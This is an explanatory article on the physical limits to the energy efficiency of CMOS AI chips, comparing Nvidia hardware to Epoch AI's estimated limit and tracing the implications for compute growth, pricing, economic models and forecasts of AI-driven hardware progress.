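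Lower precision reduces memory use and instruction overhead even less. Nvidia's 4-bit format attaches an 8-bit scale factor to every 16 numbers, so each number occupies 4.5 bits, and Nvidia gives the memory saving over FP16 as about 3.5-fold. The chip also has to fetch and decode instructions whatever the precision. An Nvidia presentation published by the National Academies puts this overhead at 20 times the energy of a single multiply-add. Nvidia has already removed most of it with tensor-core instructions, which perform many operations at once and reduce the overhead to 16 to 22% of the energy of the arithmetic.

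The larger potential gains for the B300 and Rubin partly reflect which formats Nvidia chose to improve. Chu and colleagues explain that Nvidia doubled the width of Rubin's tensor cores for FP4 and FP8 but not for 16-bit formats. Rubin performs fewer FP16 operations per joule than the B200, so it has more 16-bit headroom. The 4-bit comparison is better because it needs no conversion and covers the arithmetic that Nvidia now favours. By that comparison, Rubin is a factor of about 310 below the estimated limit. Rubin also has an 1,800-watt setting that Nvidia considers more efficient, and if the chip kept its full speed there, the factor would be about 240.

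From the H100 to Rubin, efficiency at 16 bits has risen by only about a quarter. At each chip's lowest precision it has risen about fivefold, from 2.9e12 FP8 operations per joule to 1.5e13 FP4 operations per joule. At FP8, which both chips support, the gain is 2.7-fold, and the switch to FP4 roughly doubles that. Epoch AI judges that developers had captured most of the easy gains from lower precision by 2025. If that is right, further improvement has to come from better circuits, shorter wires and lower voltages.

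These are peak figures, and whole systems are less efficient. According to SemiAnalysis, a B300 uses 1.9 kilowatts including its share of the server and network. At that power, its FP4 efficiency falls from 1.1e13 to 7.1e12 FLOP/J. Sharma takes 1e12 FLOP/J as a realistic figure for AI work in 2026, after allowing for data movement, cooling and idle time. At dense FP4, Rubin is about 1.7 times as efficient as Blackwell. Sharma writes that Rubin is not strictly more efficient per chip, but the comparison uses a B200 figure about twice as high as Nvidia's specifications support.

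### Which chips the limit covers

Ho and colleagues define CMOS narrowly enough to calculate a limit for it. Under their definition, CMOS chips compute digitally, represent information as electric charge, and keep memory separate from logic. They also lose nearly all the energy stored in a transistor or wire each time it switches.

The definition excludes analogue computing, in-memory computing (where the devices that store data also process it), optical connections, and devices that use the spin of electrons. It also excludes engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotube wires, although it allows FinFETs. Reversible computing, which recovers energy that ordinary circuits turn into heat, is excluded too. Ho and colleagues think it would require a substantial redesign of CMOS hardware, because signals would have to arrive at closely matched times.

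Some of the excluded technologies already work alongside CMOS. For example, Chu and colleagues describe how Nvidia's newest network switches have optical connections in the same package as the silicon. These links save energy when data moves between machines, but the model includes only the short wires inside a chip's arithmetic units.

### Memory traffic and other optimistic assumptions

The limit is much harder to approach when memory traffic is included. Ho and colleagues estimate that reading one bit from external memory takes about 5e-12 joules. At their estimated limit, a 4-bit operation takes 2.1e-16 joules, so fetching one 4-bit number would use as much energy as about 94,000 operations. Chips fetch less by using each number many times before replacing it, but to approach the limit they would have to reuse each number far more times than they do now.

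The H100's memory can deliver 3.35 trillion bytes a second, which at 5e-12 joules per bit takes about 134 watts, a fifth of the chip's power. If a program used the memory at full speed and everything else on the chip used no energy, efficiency would rise only about fivefold. Using less energy per memory access or reusing data more would raise that limit. The model includes some of this energy indirectly, because the length of its short wires was inferred by attributing all 700 watts to them. But in the model this energy shrinks along with the transistors, and there is little reason to expect that of connections to a separate memory chip.

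The assumptions about wires are also optimistic. IEEE projects gates 38 nm apart in 2037, a supply voltage of 0.6 volts and no reduction in wire capacitance. With those three values and its midpoints for everything else, the model gives 2.4e14 FLOP/J at 4 bits, which is about 16 times Rubin's efficiency instead of 310 times. Most of the estimated improvement is therefore beyond anything on the industry's road maps, and much of it requires packing transistors more tightly than the contacts and gates in those road maps allow.

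Other papers place the limit on efficiency lower still. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 100 femtojoules per operation as a typical estimate of the minimum for CMOS. One of the two sources it cites is Ho and colleagues, whose figure is actually 0.2 femtojoules at 4 bits, or 3.4 at 16. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* also treats the range from 1 to 100 femtojoules as beyond digital CMOS, because a multiply-add today takes at least 100 in logic alone.

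Rubin's peak figures imply about 66 femtojoules per FP4 operation, so a minimum of 100 femtojoules is wrong for 4-bit arithmetic, though it might hold at higher precision. *A 95.6-TOPS/W Deep Learning Inference Accelerator* describes an experimental Nvidia chip, made on a 5 nm process, that performs 9.6e13 operations per joule, or about 10 femtojoules per operation. The chip is six times as efficient as Rubin and within a factor of 50 of Epoch AI's limit.

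## What do these limits imply for the growth of AI computing?

How soon chips could use up a 200-fold gain in energy efficiency depends on how fast they improve. Epoch AI's 2026 overview of AI chips gives two conflicting rates, 40% a year (a doubling every 2.1 years) and a doubling every 2.7 years. These probably come from separate Epoch AI studies. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) covers only the leading AI chips and compares them at 16 bits. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found the 2.7-year doubling at FP32, in a large set of mostly ordinary GPUs. AI chips in the same study doubled their efficiency every 3.0 years.

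The time needed for a 207-fold gain is

- at 40% a year: ln 207 ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 16 years
- at a doubling every 2.7 years: log2 207 × 2.7 ≈ 21 years

Counting from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the limit in 2038 or 2043. The limit is uncertain by a factor of about five either way, which widens the range to 2033–2049.

The slower rate fits recent chips better. According to the overview, Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, released in 2020, a gain of 32% a year. From the H100 to Rubin, efficiency at FP8 rose 2.7-fold in four years, or 28% a year. Chips have improved faster only when their makers also lowered the numerical precision, and few such reductions remain.

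The starting chip and the assumed limit matter as much as the rate:

| Start | Assumed limit | Gain left | Date at 40% a year | Date at a doubling every 2.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 2022 | Epoch AI's, at 16 bits | 207 | 2038 | 2043 |
| Rubin, 2026 | Epoch AI's, at 4 bits | 310 | 2043 | 2048 |
| Rubin, 2026 | Epoch AI's model with IEEE's projections for 2037 | 16 | 2034 | 2037 |
| H100, 2022 | 100 femtojoules per operation | 7 | 2028 | 2030 |

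The last limit comes from *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, which wrongly attributes it to Ho and colleagues. The mistake matters because the article uses this limit to argue that chips already have little room left to improve and need new devices and materials. The closest figure in Ho and colleagues' paper is about 150 femtojoules, their estimate for the arithmetic in an FP16 operation on current hardware.

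### A forecast for 2028

Jacob Cannell, who writes about the physics of computing, made a nearer-term forecast in reply to Veedrac's 2021 article on transistor density. He gave a 65% chance that standard AI chips would perform about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of a hundredfold gain. He expected better transistors to contribute a factor of about two and better low-precision matrix units a factor of about five.

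Four years later, Veedrac asked the AI model Claude to estimate the progress. Claude estimated a gain of about 2.9-fold at constant precision, which would reach roughly eightfold by 2028 if the trend held. Veedrac had been more pessimistic than Cannell but found the forecast hard to grade because chips now do more of their work at lower precision.

If lower precision counts as progress and the A100 is the starting point, the tenfold gain Cannell predicted had arrived by 2026, mostly through low-precision units, as he had expected. If the B200 is three times as efficient as the A100, the A100 performs about 7.7e11 FP16 operations per joule. Rubin performs 1.5e13 at FP4, about 20 times as many.

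### More chips and more power

AI developers are increasing their use of computation much faster than chips are becoming more efficient. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, it would grow 207-fold in 3.3 years. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year and would take about six years to grow as much.

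Most of this growth therefore requires more electricity. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves by 29%, power consumption has to grow about 1.9-fold. Once efficiency stopped improving, power consumption would have to grow 2.5-fold a year to sustain the same growth in computing.

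Ho and colleagues worked out how far a single training run could grow if energy were the only constraint. They allowed it a year and as much energy as the whole world used in 2021, about 5e20 joules:

5e20 J × 2.9e14 FLOP/J ≈ 1.5e35 FLOP

They round this to 1e35 operations at 16 bits, roughly 10 billion times the computation used to train GPT-4. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts recent leading training runs at about 1e26 operations, so the limit is about a billion times as large as a current run. If training runs grew fivefold a year, they would reach the limit in 13 years, by about 2039.

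Better chips could provide only a small part of that increase. At the H100's peak efficiency, 1e26 operations take about 7e13 joules, or 20 gigawatt-hours. Going from 1e26 to 1.5e35 operations is an increase of 9.2 orders of magnitude. A 207-fold gain in efficiency would provide 2.3 of them, and the other 6.9 would have to come from using more energy.

Money would probably run out first. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 5e20 joules would cost about $14 trillion, more than a tenth of the world's annual economic output. Ho and colleagues don't claim that such a run is practical, and they mention the difficulty of financing it and of building large enough clusters. They think a run of more than 1e35 operations would probably need radically different technology, such as reversible computing.

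The limit is closer if the same energy budget has to cover all AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. They would use 9.5e17 joules if they ran at full power for a year, about a 500th of the world's energy use in 2021. With chips 200 times as efficient, AI computing could grow about 100,000-fold before it needed all that energy. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, that would take about 13 years.

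### Electricity sets a minimum price

Efficiency also limits how cheap computation can become. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6e7 joules, so at the estimated limit it would buy

3.6e7 J × 2.9e14 FLOP/J ≈ 1e22 FLOP

at 16 bits, even if the chips were free. Including its purchase price, the H100 delivers about 5e18 operations per dollar. The price of computation could therefore fall by a factor of about 2,000, of which free hardware would contribute 11 and better efficiency the rest. A millionfold fall, like the one Cotra assumed, would need much cheaper electricity, lower precision or another technology.

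This floor has little influence on the market yet, because electricity adds only about a tenth to the cost of an H100. But Ho and colleagues point out that Nvidia and other makers charge far more for a chip than it costs to manufacture, and that powering a chip over its lifetime is beginning to cost about as much as manufacturing it. If competition forced prices down, electricity would quickly become a larger share of the total cost.

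Electricity's share of computing costs may already be rising. Epoch AI finds that, over the longer run, operations per joule and operations per dollar have grown at about the same rate, which would keep the share constant. Since 2023, however, operations per dollar have grown 49% a year. If that continued while operations per joule grew 29 to 40% a year, electricity would cost as much as the hardware after 16 to 37 years.

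The calculation also leaves out the electricity used by the rest of the data centre. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs use only about 40% of an AI data centre's power, and cooling, networking and other equipment use the rest. Including that power raises the H100's five-year electricity bill from about $3,000 to $7,700 and lowers the maximum number of operations a dollar could buy from 1e22 to about 4e21.

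### The limit inside an economic model

Epoch AI uses its efficiency estimate in an economic model described in *GATE* (2025). The model simulates how spending on chips and research leads to more capable AI, how that AI automates work, and how the resulting growth pays for more chips. It needs a ceiling on hardware because research would otherwise make computation cheaper forever.

The starting point is an H100, which performs 1e15 FP16 operations per second and costs $40,000. That gives about 1e18 operations per year for each dollar spent on hardware. For the maximum, *GATE* combines the estimated limit of 5e15 FLOP/J with electricity at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of today's price:

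5e15 FLOP/J × 3.6e8 J per dollar ≈ 1.8e24 FLOP per dollar

The model rounds this down to 1e24 and divides it by ten years of use, which gives 1e23 operations per year per dollar, 100,000 times the starting value.

The starting value is for 16-bit computation, while the ceiling uses a 4-bit limit. *GATE* gives the 16-bit limit, 3e14 FLOP/J, but doesn't use it in the calculation. Using it would make the ceiling about 1.1e22, allowing an 11,000-fold improvement. Keeping electricity at 10 cents as well would lower the ceiling to 1.1e21, close to the bottom of the model's allowed range (1e21 to 1e25).

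In the model, a lower ceiling slows progress long before chips reach it, because the growth rate of hardware efficiency is proportional to the number of orders of magnitude that remain. Halfway to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale, progress is half as fast as it would otherwise be. If the underlying rate stayed at the model's initial 27.5% a year, a thousandfold improvement in operations per dollar would take 38 years with the published ceiling and 46 with the 16-bit one.

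The same rule would also delay when chips approach the limit on energy efficiency. If efficiency improved by a constant 40% a year, chips would come within a factor of two of Epoch AI's limit in 14 years, but with the slowdown they would take 32 years. If efficiency started out doubling every 2.7 years, the slowdown would increase the time from 18 years to 42. It is uncertain whether progress would slow in this way, but this seems more likely than a steady trend that stops abruptly at the limit.

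A second limit applies to all the world's computers together, because nearly all the energy they use becomes heat. The model caps their energy use at 1% of what the Earth radiates in a year. That is about 5e22 joules, a hundred times what people use today. Multiplying this by the efficiency limit gives roughly 2e38 operations a year at 4 bits, equivalent to about 1.5e37 at 16 bits.

Converting this second ceiling makes little difference to whether AI can automate the whole economy in the model. The default assumption is that full automation requires a training run of about 3e36 "effective" operations, a measure that includes gains from better software. Even if software didn't improve, a year of computing at the lower ceiling would be enough. But the default is very uncertain, with a range from 1e33 to 1e41.

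A more basic problem with the price ceiling, which Epoch AI acknowledges, is that it assumes engineers can reach the best possible efficiency, energy companies can reach the lowest possible price, and nothing else gets in the way. According to *GATE*, other bottlenecks may take effect first, which is partly why it allows two orders of magnitude on either side of the default. Manufacturing is an obvious candidate, since the ceiling includes only the price of electricity and not the cost of making a chip near the physical limit.

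### Could AI improve chips much further?

Researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, used the 200-fold figure to estimate how far AI could speed up its own development. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three ways this could happen: AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or run the factories that make chips. Each would provide more computing power or make better use of it, leading to AI that could do the same work better.

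The size of such an acceleration depends partly on the distance to physical limits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) allows about two orders of magnitude for better chips of the present kind, based on Epoch AI's estimate. With other technologies that approach the Landauer limit, it allows about six. At that limit, a joule pays for about 3e20 bit erasures. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it must erase at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to include intermediate steps:

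3e20 erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per operation = 3e19 FLOP/J

Compared with about 1e13 FLOP/J for present chips, that is an improvement of 6.5 orders of magnitude.

Ten erasures per operation is very optimistic for a circuit of ordinary logic gates. An AND gate takes two bits and returns one, so a multiplier loses information at almost every step. Ho and colleagues' midpoint estimate is 300 switches for a 4-bit operation, or about 1,200 for an 8-bit one. If each switch used as much energy as one erasure at the Landauer limit, the maximum would be about 2.9e17 FLOP/J, 4.5 orders of magnitude above present chips. Their margin for reliability would lower that maximum by one or two orders of magnitude. A gain of six orders would probably require at least partly reversible circuits, although Forethought presents it as a limit for irreversible ones.

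Chip technology contributes about 6 orders of magnitude to Forethought's estimates, compared with about 12 from software and 5 from making more chips with energy available on Earth, for a total of 23. Capturing all the sun's energy would add another 9. Davidson and colleagues equate three orders of magnitude with one jump in capability like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so chip technology would add about two such jumps, or less than one with CMOS alone.

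Davidson and colleagues give a 65% chance that AI-driven chip research alone could sustain accelerating progress, and a 75% chance that it could do so in combination with software research. Acceleration requires each doubling of research effort to produce more than one doubling of results. In the past, doubling all the inputs to hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of operations per dollar. They expect a lower return when AI supplies only the intellectual work, and they expect that return to fall further as chips approach physical limits.

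High returns to research would also exhaust the available improvements sooner. If energy efficiency responded to research as strongly as operations per dollar have, chips would use up a 200-fold gain by the time total research inputs had tripled. Forethought's 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement would last until those inputs had grown about 20-fold.
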